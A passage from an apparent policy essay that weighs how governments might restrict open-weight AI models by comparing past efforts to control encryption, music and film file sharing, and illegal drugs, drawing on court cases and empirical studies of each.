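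The US government might also act against the companies that host Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions law may be a poor tool, because the main statute bars the president from restricting "informational materials". The Harvard essay notes that even Fable and its answers arguably qualify, and the argument seems stronger for a file that anyone may read and copy.

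Within days of the shutdown, McGuire said that if the government's reaction to Fable was right, the government could not possibly permit an open version of Mythos. He said one might arrive in about eight months, which would be early 2027. A letter could not switch off an open model. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, compared the June order to Washington's attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of powerful encryption software and noted that such efforts have generally failed.

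## What did attempts to control encryption show?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, few outside governments and armies had the best methods. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a paper on public-key cryptography. In this system, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key that unscrambles it, so strangers can write to each other securely without first sharing a secret.

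By the early 1990s, anyone with a home computer could run strong encryption. American officials wanted to keep it from foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, but people could copy the software for almost nothing and use it without anyone noticing.

### A program on the munitions list

Until 1996, US law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, describes how the rules also limited key length. Companies could usually export software for ordinary customers only with keys of 40 bits or fewer, which would stop a casual snooper but not an intelligence agency. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tries a billion a second would get through them in about 18 minutes. At that speed,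 a 56-bit key would take more than two years and a 128-bit key about 10^22 years.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon turned up abroad, and the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993. Investigators could easily see that foreigners had PGP, but they also had to show who had exported it. Zimmermann had given the program to friends, who put it on American computer networks, and anyone could have copied it from there. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging anyone.

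The rules that the Commerce Department took over that year also exempted source code printed on paper, though they covered the same code on a disk. PGP's supporters printed the program as a book, took it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the White House proposed a different approach, which would let the public have strong encryption if the government could still get the keys. Government engineers designed the Clipper chip for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data. Police who had obtained both halves of the chip's key could use that data to work out the key for the call.

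The receiving chip checked that this block was genuine, but the check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, or less than an hour. The call would then have strong encryption and a block that was useless to the police.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow", though privacy groups and industry had already opposed the chip for a year. Few people outside government bought the telephone device that contained it. The scheme was voluntary, and someone planning a crime could use other encryption, so the police would mostly have gained access to the calls of people with no reason to evade them. Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys, and offered permission to export stronger products in return, but they eventually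 abandoned this plan too.

### Why did Washington retreat?

The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, then relaxed the limits on keys. In September 1999 it announced the end of nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, and new rules followed in January 2000.

The controls lasted eight years after PGP became freely available abroad in 1991, so the common explanation for their end, that nobody can control software, seems incomplete. Kehl and colleagues report that the controls led many companies to sell weaker versions of their products overseas or stay out of foreign markets. A determined user could find PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and the law could be enforced against the companies that made browsers. If the aim was to delay the everyday use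 of strong encryption, the controls probably succeeded for several years.

Foreign supply made that success expensive for American companies. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A German bank that couldn't buy strong encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere, so the American company lost a sale and American intelligence gained nothing. By the mid-1990s, experts were already projecting losses of billions of dollars. This commercial pressure seems the best explanation for the retreat, because it grew as foreign products improved and came from firms that the government wanted to help. The controls also harmed security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

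Encryption controls also faced legal challenges as restrictions on speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him he needed one for the source code, a paper on the mathematics and his instructions in English. Bernstein sued and won in the district court. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld that judgment by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

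The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations, because cryptographers use code to explain their ideas precisely to one another. The government replied that code can also operate a computer, but the majority answered that a practical function doesn't remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. The majority also objected to the licensing procedure because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline for applications referred to the president, and didn't allow disappointed applicants to ask a court to review the decision.

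The ruling came four months before the White House's announcement, so it may have hurried the government. But the district court's injunction was on hold during the appeal, and the panel's reasoning covered source code, whereas the government also freed finished retail products. Fear of losing the case can't easily explain that broader change. On 30 September 1999 an order, also entitled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never ruled on it, because the government had changed the rules. Lawyers can still cite the opinion for its argument, but it is not binding precedent.

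Public distrust is the hardest cause to assess. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip after hearing what it was. But people can oppose a proposal without feeling less bound by the law, and there seems to be no direct measurement of whether the export rules weakened people's belief that they ought to obey. Nobody knows how many people broke those rules by sending PGP to a friend abroad. Evidence from later disputes is also limited, consisting mostly of court challenges and open letters, which show how strongly organised opponents feel but reveal little about everyone else.

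### Where the police looked instead

Encryption hides what a message says while it travels, but people still have to write and read it on a device, and messaging services have to know where to deliver it. The police therefore turned to devices, the companies that run the services, and metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. If a suspected smuggler phones the same warehouse before every delivery, that is useful evidence even if nobody can listen to the calls. Metadata can also reveal a great deal about innocent people, such as who regularly calls a cancer clinic.

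The shift to devices became a public argument in 2016, when the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* suggests that this may have been the first time people discussed encryption at the dinner table. The FBI needed access to one device, and it already knew that the device's user was an attacker. It dropped its demand after someone else found a way into the phone.

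EncroChat sold modified phones with an encrypted messaging service, mostly to criminals. French police traced its servers to France and in 2020, working with Dutch police, sent the phones software that copied their messages. The police did not need to break the encryption because the phones held readable copies of the messages.

In 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that the EncroChat operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide and the seizure or freezing of close to €900 million in criminal funds. EncroChat had more than 60,000 users, so there was about one arrest for every nine users, although some of those arrested may never have owned an EncroChat phone. Many customers moved to a rival, Sky ECC, which police also broke into. The FBI secretly ran a third service, ANOM, and in June 2021 police forces announced more than 800 arrests from that operation.

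These results are far better than anything the Clipper chip achieved, mostly because the phone companies had gathered so many suspects on their networks. The companies also ran servers that police could find, and they had to sell subscriptions. The method would be much harder to justify against an ordinary messaging app, because police would be copying the messages of millions of people to catch a few. Even with EncroChat, defence lawyers have objected that French secrecy about the software prevents them from testing how the police got their evidence.

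### The UK's notice to Apple

Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' iCloud backups, so it can open a backup when the law requires. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most iCloud data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt that data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the British government issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to maintain its ability to help investigators.

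Apple received such a notice and stopped offering the setting to new British users in February 2025. Existing users will have to switch it off to keep their accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline by late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The government reportedly withdrew one notice and issued another that was believed to apply only to the UK.

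For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected this position on 19 November. The tribunal found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation of the notice that they couldn't already learn elsewhere. It has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing should follow in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act may not allow the government to regulate a company's security features at all, and that the notice may interfere with privacy more than its aim requires.

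The government argues that judges should be able to authorise searches of online storage, as they already can for a criminal's home, car or parcels. It says the notice only requires Apple to continue giving the help it has given for years, and that elected governments and judges should make such decisions rather than technology companies. This argument is serious, because most iCloud users already let Apple hold their keys and few people consider that oppressive.

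But a search warrant for one house does not weaken the neighbours' locks, whereas removing the setting takes protection against hackers and dishonest insiders from every British customer who wanted it. Martin also recalls that in 2018 officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned that investigators had access. That is plausible for careless criminals, who tend to keep the default settings, but less so for someone who had already looked for an optional setting and turned it on.

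### Scanning before encryption

Messages with end-to-end encryption are readable only on the sender's and recipient's devices. Device-side scanning, also known as client-side scanning, would check them there, so nobody would have to break the encryption. The phone would hold a list of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. When someone sent a picture, the app would compute its fingerprint, compare it with the list, and report a match before encrypting the picture.

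The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a law against child sexual abuse online included scanning on users' devices, as Rudl recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Hal Abelson and thirteen co-authors, including Diffie and Blaze, had argued against such scanning a year earlier in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarizes their argument as being that the scanning amounts in practice to bulk interception across every device.

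Critics also object that the scanner would give hackers a new target, because it would have access to everyone's private pictures. Offenders could alter a picture until its fingerprint no longer matched, or use an app without the scanner. Someone could also make a harmless picture that falsely matched and send it to an enemy. Researchers produced false matches of this kind within weeks of Apple announcing its scanning system in 2021, and Apple later abandoned the plan.

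The privacy objection is that the scanner might look for other things too. A list of fingerprints doesn't reveal the pictures it came from, so users could not check whether a government had added a banned political cartoon. The scan would also cover everyone, whether the police suspected them or not, which makes it similar to the household searches that Bentham rejected.

Child-protection groups start from a different difficulty, which is that victims of child abuse are often too young to complain and the people who exchange pictures of it have no wish to. Complaints bring many posted deepfakes to light, but they may never come in these cases, so a scan can be the only way to discover the abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to find and remove such images, says that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse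 campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the foundation has told the Irish government, which is chairing the EU talks on the law, that children's safety online is at risk unless negotiators reach agreement "without delay". Murphy (2026) reports in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* that Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance also wants permanent rules and asks that they balance online privacy rights.

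Their argument is strongest for known images. Suppose people send 10 billion pictures a day through a service. If matching against known images errs once in a billion pictures, it wrongly flags ten a day. Finding new images requires a program that classifies what a picture shows, and if that errs once in 10,000, it wrongly flags a million a day. Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse, requires a program to classify conversations, and it could easily misclassify a joke or a worried parent's message. But known images are ones that somebody has already found, so a law limited to them would miss much abuse that is still going on.

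The European Parliament rejected device-side scanning, and so did the member states after years of negotiation. In July 2026 the EU extended until April 2028 a temporary law that lets companies scan messages voluntarily. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan messages under this law.

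Negotiators hope to agree on a permanent law on 8 December. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and particular suspects, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for new images and grooming too. The protection of encrypted messages had seemed settled, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, as chair, has proposed dropping the wording that explicitly protects them. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow voluntary scanning on devices. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post on a campaigner's website.

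### How far the comparison with model weights goes

Model weights resemble PGP in that anyone can copy the file and use it at home, and no government can recall it. As with encryption, the technology is also available from foreign suppliers, and the best open-weight model is now Chinese. If the United States banned publishing weights, American companies would probably make the same complaint, that they were losing customers while foreigners got the technology anyway.

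The claim that publishing code is speech applies less well to model weights, because people can't read weights as they read source code. But if courts did treat publishing weights as speech, the Bernstein panel's objections to unlimited discretion and a lack of deadlines would also apply to a licence requirement for publishing them.

Zimmermann and Bernstein each wrote an encryption program without a large company behind them, and no export officer could have known they were doing it. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, is expensive and conspicuous, so a government can slow the making of new models as it never could with encryption programs, even though it has no more power over copies of a model than it had over copies of those programs. Delay may also be more useful for AI because it gives software maintainers time to repair flaws, whereas delaying strong encryption left ordinary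 users with weak protection for longer.

Encryption is also mainly protective. Banks, hospitals and shops depend on it, and a weakness that helps the police can help thieves too. Open-weight models also have protective uses, but the same model that can repair software can be used to attack it. Limiting a specific dangerous ability is therefore easier to justify than weakening everybody's encryption.

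Even device-side scanning would cover only part of what people can do with a model at home. The EU's proposals apply to pictures and messages that people send through a service. If a student made a fake picture on a laptop and never sent it, the scanner would not check it.

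## What did the enforcement of copyright against file sharing show?

People who swapped music files over the internet were easier to observe than people who encrypted their email. On the networks that followed Napster, which made file sharing popular in 1999, users download files directly from one another. BitTorrent, the most popular method by the late 2000s, splits a file into pieces, and everyone downloading the file also uploads pieces to others. Their computers need each other's internet addresses to do this, so an investigator for a record company could join like any other user and write down the addresses of people sharing a song.

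An IP address leads only to an account, and usually only the internet provider knows whose it is. Copyright owners tried suing the people behind the addresses, sending them warnings through their providers, and blocking the websites where people found the files. Meanwhile, other companies began to offer music and films legally online.

### Suing individuals

The American record industry began suing individual file sharers in 2003. In 2007 a Minnesota jury ordered one of them, Jammie Thomas, to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty that size outweighs a gain of $200 even if the chance of paying it is one in 1,100, though few people could pay that much.

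*Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) describes two studies of how file sharing responded to the industry's announcements about lawsuits. File sharing fell after the industry announced the lawsuits, then rose when it announced that only major offenders were at risk. The possible penalty had not changed, so small-scale sharers were apparently responding to the lower chance of being sued.

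Sweden provides a cleaner test. Its 2009 law, known as IPRED after the EU directive behind it, let a copyright owner take evidence about an internet address to court and ask for the customer's name. The law covered people who uploaded protected works or downloaded them in large volumes, which included most BitTorrent users. On 1 April, the day the law took effect, Swedish internet traffic fell by 40 percent.

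Norway and Finland had no such reform that year, so Adermon and Liang used them for comparison. In the final version of their study, *Piracy and music sales* (2014), they estimate that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 percent and raised music sales by 36 percent over the first six months. After that, the effects disappeared almost completely. In the 2010 working paper, whose estimates differ slightly, traffic was down 22.5 percent in the first three months and 14.3 percent in the next three, and by the end of the year the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

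Swedes probably learned that the risk was lower than they had feared. Copyright owners had brought only a few cases by October 2010, and none had yet obtained a customer's name because all were under appeal. Several providers had said they would destroy the logs that linked addresses to customers. The trial of the operators of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, had also frightened people in spring 2009, but that fear probably faded as the trial left the news. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) quotes the researchers' conclusion that convictions seem "a necessary ingredient" of long-run success.

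Traffic is an imperfect measure of piracy because it also includes lawful streaming, so some of its recovery may have come from people who had switched to lawful services. But the extra CD sales faded at the same time, which suggests that many people went back to file sharing.

### Warning households in France

France tried warnings before punishment with a 2009 law known as HADOPI, after the agency that enforced it. The agency emailed an internet customer after a first detected infringement and sent a registered letter after a second. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the customer's connection for up to a month.

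Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared the four major record labels' iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. French sales were 22 to 25 percent higher than the comparison predicted. The increase began in March 2009, when a debate in parliament made the law widely known, about seven months before the law took effect and eighteen months before the agency sent its first warning. The estimated rise was 30 percent for rap and hip hop, the genres that French people pirated most, and 7 percent for little-pirated genres such as classical and jazz. One would expect this pattern if piracy had fallen, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal rise in every genre.

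The researchers estimate that the law increased iTunes music sales by €13.8 million a year, while it reportedly cost about €12 million to run. The record labels supplied the data, and their international trade body paid Danaher for presenting the results, though the researchers say they worked independently.

*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial deterrent effect. In a May 2012 survey, 2,000 French internet users put the chance of the agency catching an illegal downloader at 36 percent on average. People who thought detection more likely were not significantly less likely to use the networks the agency monitored, after a statistical correction for the possibility that their own file sharing had shaped their answers.

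The agency monitored only peer-to-peer networks like BitTorrent, not direct-download sites. Arnold and colleagues found signs that people with many file sharers in their social circle, who presumably knew more about the alternatives, had moved to unmonitored channels. Warnings were also a weak threat. Someone caught for the first time paid nothing, and by December 2013 the agency had sent about 2.4 million first warnings, while only 54 cases, or about one for every 44,000 first warnings, had led to legal action.

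Arnold and colleagues think iTunes sales rose because the publicity taught people about lawful services, not because people were afraid. Danaher and colleagues point out that the agency didn't promote those services until mid-2010, long after sales had risen. But press coverage had started earlier and could have informed people as well as frightened them, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

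The two findings can be reconciled, because the survey failed to find deterrence but did not rule it out. The sales effect amounts to 90,000 extra songs a week, or about one for every 700 people in France, and a survey of 2,000 people could easily miss a change that small. The survey also compared French people with one another, so it would not show an effect if the publicity made everyone slightly more cautious, whatever level of risk they reported. The corrected estimate implied that a ten-point rise in perceived risk cut the use of monitored networks by about five points, but the margin of error included zero.

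### Blocking one website or many

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which together had 98 percent of the market, to block piracy sites in several waves. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three of these waves using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. Everybody faced the same blocks, but they affected frequent visitors to the blocked sites much more than people who had never used them, so the researchers could compare how heavy and light users changed their behaviour.

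In May 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then Britain's most popular piracy site. Its heaviest users' average visits fell from 231 a month to 12. Their visits to other BitTorrent sites rose from 80 to 103 a month, and some used virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around a block by making a user appear to be in another country. The researchers found no lasting increase in the use of paid streaming.

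The providers blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. After each of these waves, affected users increased their use of paid streaming by 7 to 12 percent. The 2014 blocks also seem to have reduced visits to piracy sites that were still open.

Danaher and colleagues explain the difference by the effort of finding a substitute. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to search among unfamiliar sites, some of which carry malicious software, and a subscription may come to seem easier. Earlier studies they review fit this explanation. When German authorities closed Kino.to, which only linked to films stored elsewhere, new sites replaced it. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes of files itself, and its closure raised digital film revenues by 6.5 to 8.5 percent.

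Both the number of blocked sites and the quality of lawful services changed between 2012 and 2014. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to piracy sites later in that period had better lawful services to turn to. The researchers also followed users for only three months after each wave of blocking and could not say how long the effects lasted, as Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) notes. The 2018 version of the paper discloses that their research centre receives gifts from the film industry and states that the work had no outside editorial control.

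The move of AI models from Civitai to Hugging Face resembles what happened after the Pirate Bay block, because the uploaders already knew of another site. If the British results carry over, a rule about such models would work much better when applied to all the large hosting sites at once.

### Did lawful streaming do more?

The Swedish law's effect on digital music sales outlasted its other effects. By the end of 2009, the extra sales of physical music had faded, but the extra digital sales were still growing. Adermon and Liang suggest that streaming services such as Spotify, whose free version was invitation-only, could not admit everyone at once. New users may then have formed a habit that continued after they stopped fearing a lawsuit.

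Surveys in the 2010 working paper support this. In June 2009, 60 percent of Swedish file sharers said that the law had led them to stop or cut back. About half of those people said they were using free, advertising-funded streaming instead, and 17 percent said they were buying more music. A year later, the researchers asked 216 people why they were using file-sharing sites less. Respondents could give more than one reason, and 56 percent named Spotify while 34 percent named the law.

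These surveys can't separate the two causes, since some people may have moved to Spotify because of the law. They also rely on people to report their own illegal behaviour. Still, a good lawful service gives people a reason to stop pirating whatever their chance of getting caught, so its effect seems more likely to last.

### Opinions that did not move

For *Intellectual property law compliance in Europe* (2012), Svensson and Larsson surveyed 1,047 Swedish internet users aged 15 to 25 shortly before the law took effect and another 1,047 six months afterwards. According to The Local's *Support for file sharing remains high in Sweden* (2012), the law had failed to change public opinion, and neither file sharers nor the people around them thought file sharing was wrong. Svensson told the newspaper that the law had "no support in the public's sense of justice". Two months after the law took effect,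 the Pirate Party won 7 percent of the Swedish vote in the European elections.

The law evidently didn't persuade young Swedes that file sharing was wrong. But if their opinions didn't change, it didn't lower their respect for copyright either, perhaps because they already had little. People may disobey a law they already thought unjust without losing respect for law in general, a possibility discussed in a later section.

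Ben Depoorter and co-authors have argued from experiments that harsh enforcement can strengthen file sharers' opposition to copyright. What people say in an experiment is weaker evidence than what they do, but the finding is a reason for caution about using larger fines to make up for rare detection. In a later theoretical paper, *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, Arnold and colleagues find that under a system of warnings, only a larger punishment is certain to deter. Larger punishments could therefore deter people and also turn them against the law.

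Enforcement can also lead people to hide their identities. Larsson and Svensson (2010), in *Compliance or obscurity?*, warned that a law forcing providers to identify their customers would disturb the ordinary, weak anonymity of the internet unless social norms supported it. TorrentFreak reports that hundreds of thousands of people took steps to get around the Swedish law. Neither copyright owners nor police investigating more serious crimes can easily trace someone who uses a VPN.

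### When is an internet provider responsible for its customers?

American record companies also tried to hold internet providers liable for their customers' infringement. A monitoring firm, MarkMonitor, sent Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices of infringement. The companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who failed to pay, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019, or almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

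The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. Under its ruling, a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can show intent by proving that the company induced people to infringe or that its service was "tailored to that infringement". Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses. Continuing to serve particular customers it knew were infringing was not enough to make it liable.

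All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote separately. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, she was concerned that the majority's rule undercuts the incentives in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. That law protects providers from liability if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that faces no liability does not need this protection, so it has less reason to have such a policy.

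After *Cox*, a provider has less reason to avoid learning about infringement, as some gatekeepers do, but also less reason to act on the notices it receives. There are good arguments against letting providers decide whether to close an account. A notice identifies an account, and closing it cuts off everyone in the household, including those who never shared a file.

A network operator that carries an open-weight model to a customer is in much the same position as Cox, so it is unlikely to be liable for the customer's copyright infringement just because somebody has warned it. A website that advertises a tool for infringing would be easier to sue. But *Cox* is a ruling on copyright law, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for fraud or fake nude pictures, or stop Congress from creating specific duties. The British blocking orders suit a network operator better than general liability does,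 because the court decides which sites are unlawful and the operator only has to block the names on a list, without judging its customers or reading what they send.

### Which effects lasted?

No study followed all these measures for the same length of time. Fear of lawsuits in Sweden wore off within about six months. The French sales increase lasted at least two years, until the data ended in May 2011, but it may have come from publicity about lawful services. Blocking many sites worked for the three months that researchers measured. The shift to lawful digital music is the most convincing lasting change. Enforcement seems to have helped by encouraging people to switch when a good alternative was becoming available.

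That remedy works only where someone can lawfully supply what people want. File sharers mostly wanted music and films, which companies could sell them. A hosted image generator can likewise draw away people who would otherwise make ordinary pictures with an open model at home, but it can't lawfully offer the student a fake nude of a classmate.

File sharing was also partly public, because people had to connect to strangers to get a song, and some of those strangers worked for record companies. MarkMonitor could gather its evidence against Cox's customers without entering their homes or searching their computers. A model that runs on a laptop doesn't connect to anyone, so there would be no IP addresses to collect. Even the brief fear in Sweden depended on people believing that someone was watching, and it would be much harder to make them believe that under a law against what they do with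 a model at home.

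## What did drug enforcement show?

The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933 without making it a crime to drink. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, so the law applied to breweries, distilleries and saloons, which officials could easily see. People could still legally drink at home what they had bought before the ban.

Bootleg sales went unreported, so Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimates drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. Drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. It barely changed just after repeal and returned to roughly its earlier level only later.

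These measures are rough, because deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, may come years after the drinking, and arrests for drunkenness depend partly on how many drunk people the police choose to arrest. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, using state-level data, estimates that national Prohibition cut cirrhosis by only 10 to 20 percent. The lack of a jump at repeal also suggests that the ban was no longer reducing consumption much by 1933, although the Depression may have hidden some of the ban's effect.

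Prohibition closed the visible alcohol suppliers, and hidden ones gradually replaced them. Their customers could not check what they were drinking. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that when cities allowed alcohol again, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent. That category includes poisoning, and the researchers think adulterated alcohol explains much of the change.

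### Cutting off an ingredient

Makers of the stimulant methamphetamine need precursor chemicals, some of which are also ingredients in cold medicines. A company that sells these chemicals in bulk is easier to find than a laboratory in someone's kitchen, because it has premises, customers and accounts.

In mid-1995 the US government cut off a major supply of precursor chemicals for illegal laboratories. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reports that admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general decline in drug use is an unlikely explanation.

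The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within eighteen. If admissions halved and then recovered steadily over those eighteen months, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a substantial benefit, and it didn't require police to search users' homes. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

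Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Most of the controls were American and aimed at methamphetamine. They judged 14 effective: both closures of companies that had diverted chemicals, five of the ten rules for wholesalers, and only seven of the 25 rules for retail sales. Retail rules don't reach large producers, who don't buy their ingredients at pharmacies.

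A retail rule could reduce the number of laboratories without making the drug less available. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that state limits on sales of cold medicines cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. According to Giommoni and colleagues, the same research found no difference in price or consumption. To explain this, they cite work by Freylejer and Orr, who found that the rules more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that imports from Mexico replaced much of the lost production and removed 62 to 83 percent of the effect on price. The Bureau of Justice Assistance (2019), part of the US Justice Department, also says that precursor rules and police raids pushed production into "super labs" in northern Mexico.

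Something similar happened in the Czech Republic, where small producers had supplied most of the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds that precursor rules did not reduce arrests or poisonings and that organised crime became more involved. Displacement can therefore leave a government with a more difficult adversary than before.

The most lasting effects in the review followed a 2006 American rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical that cocaine producers use. The price of cocaine in the United States doubled, the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32 percent, and use had barely recovered eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues want stronger evidence before accepting results this striking. Other countries also import cocaine from South America, so a real shortage of the chemical should have disrupted their markets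 too, and researchers could check whether it did. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes the reductions in cocaine supply after American controls on precursor chemicals as temporary and their cause as unclear.

Precursor controls may also be getting harder to apply. Midgette and Reuter (2024) note that makers of synthetic drugs can choose among many substitute chemicals, and Giommoni and colleagues describe "designer precursors" that chemists created to get around the rules. Still, a recent crackdown seems to have had an effect. Small Wars Journal reports that after China acted against the trafficking of precursors to Mexico, fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, became scarce in some areas and much less pure.

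### Why arresting dealers does less

In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) report that prohibition raises drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but they found little evidence that more arrests, prison sentences or seizures raise prices further. In theory they should, because dealers who face a higher risk of prison should demand more money, and the higher price should put off some buyers. The studies they reviewed were few and had serious problems, so tougher enforcement may have some effect that researchers have missed.

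The American experience makes it unlikely that enforcement has a large effect on drug prices. A dealer's risk of prison rose fivefold or more (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010, *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*), yet prices fell sharply as enforcement expanded (MacCoun and Martin, 2008, *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*). Prices might have fallen further without the arrests, but the policy did not make drugs expensive.

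Seizures abroad have little effect partly because drugs are cheap at the start of the supply chain. In MacCoun and Martin's example, cocaine worth $1,500 in Colombia is worth $15,000 at the US border and $110,000 on American streets. If police in Colombia seized half of what traffickers bought there, the traffickers could make up the loss by buying twice as much. That would add $1,500 to their costs, which is less than 1.5 percent of the cocaine's street value.

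Street dealers are easy to replace too, since a gang needs only another person willing to stand on the corner, whereas the methamphetamine laboratories had to find a new source of a scarce chemical. Acting against suppliers seems to work best when there are few of them and their customers can't easily use something else.

### How police find drugs that people hide

Someone can keep and use a drug at home without anyone else noticing, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to report the sale. Police therefore look for visible signs of possession, such as a person smoking in a park or a quick exchange on a street corner. They may also stop a driver for a broken light and find drugs during a search.

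The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) reports more than 1.2 million arrests for drug possession in the United States in 1998, half of them for marijuana. Simple possession accounted for 80 percent of drug arrests by state and local police, but only 2 percent of federal drug arrests, because federal agents concentrated on trafficking.

For any one user, though, the risk was small. MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues (2008), in *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?*, cite an estimate that a marijuana user had a 3 percent chance of arrest in a year. Someone who smoked once a week would face a risk of about one in 1,700 each time. Under the deterrence condition from an earlier section, the penalty would have to outweigh the pleasure of one evening's smoking by a factor of more than 1,700 to deter that person.

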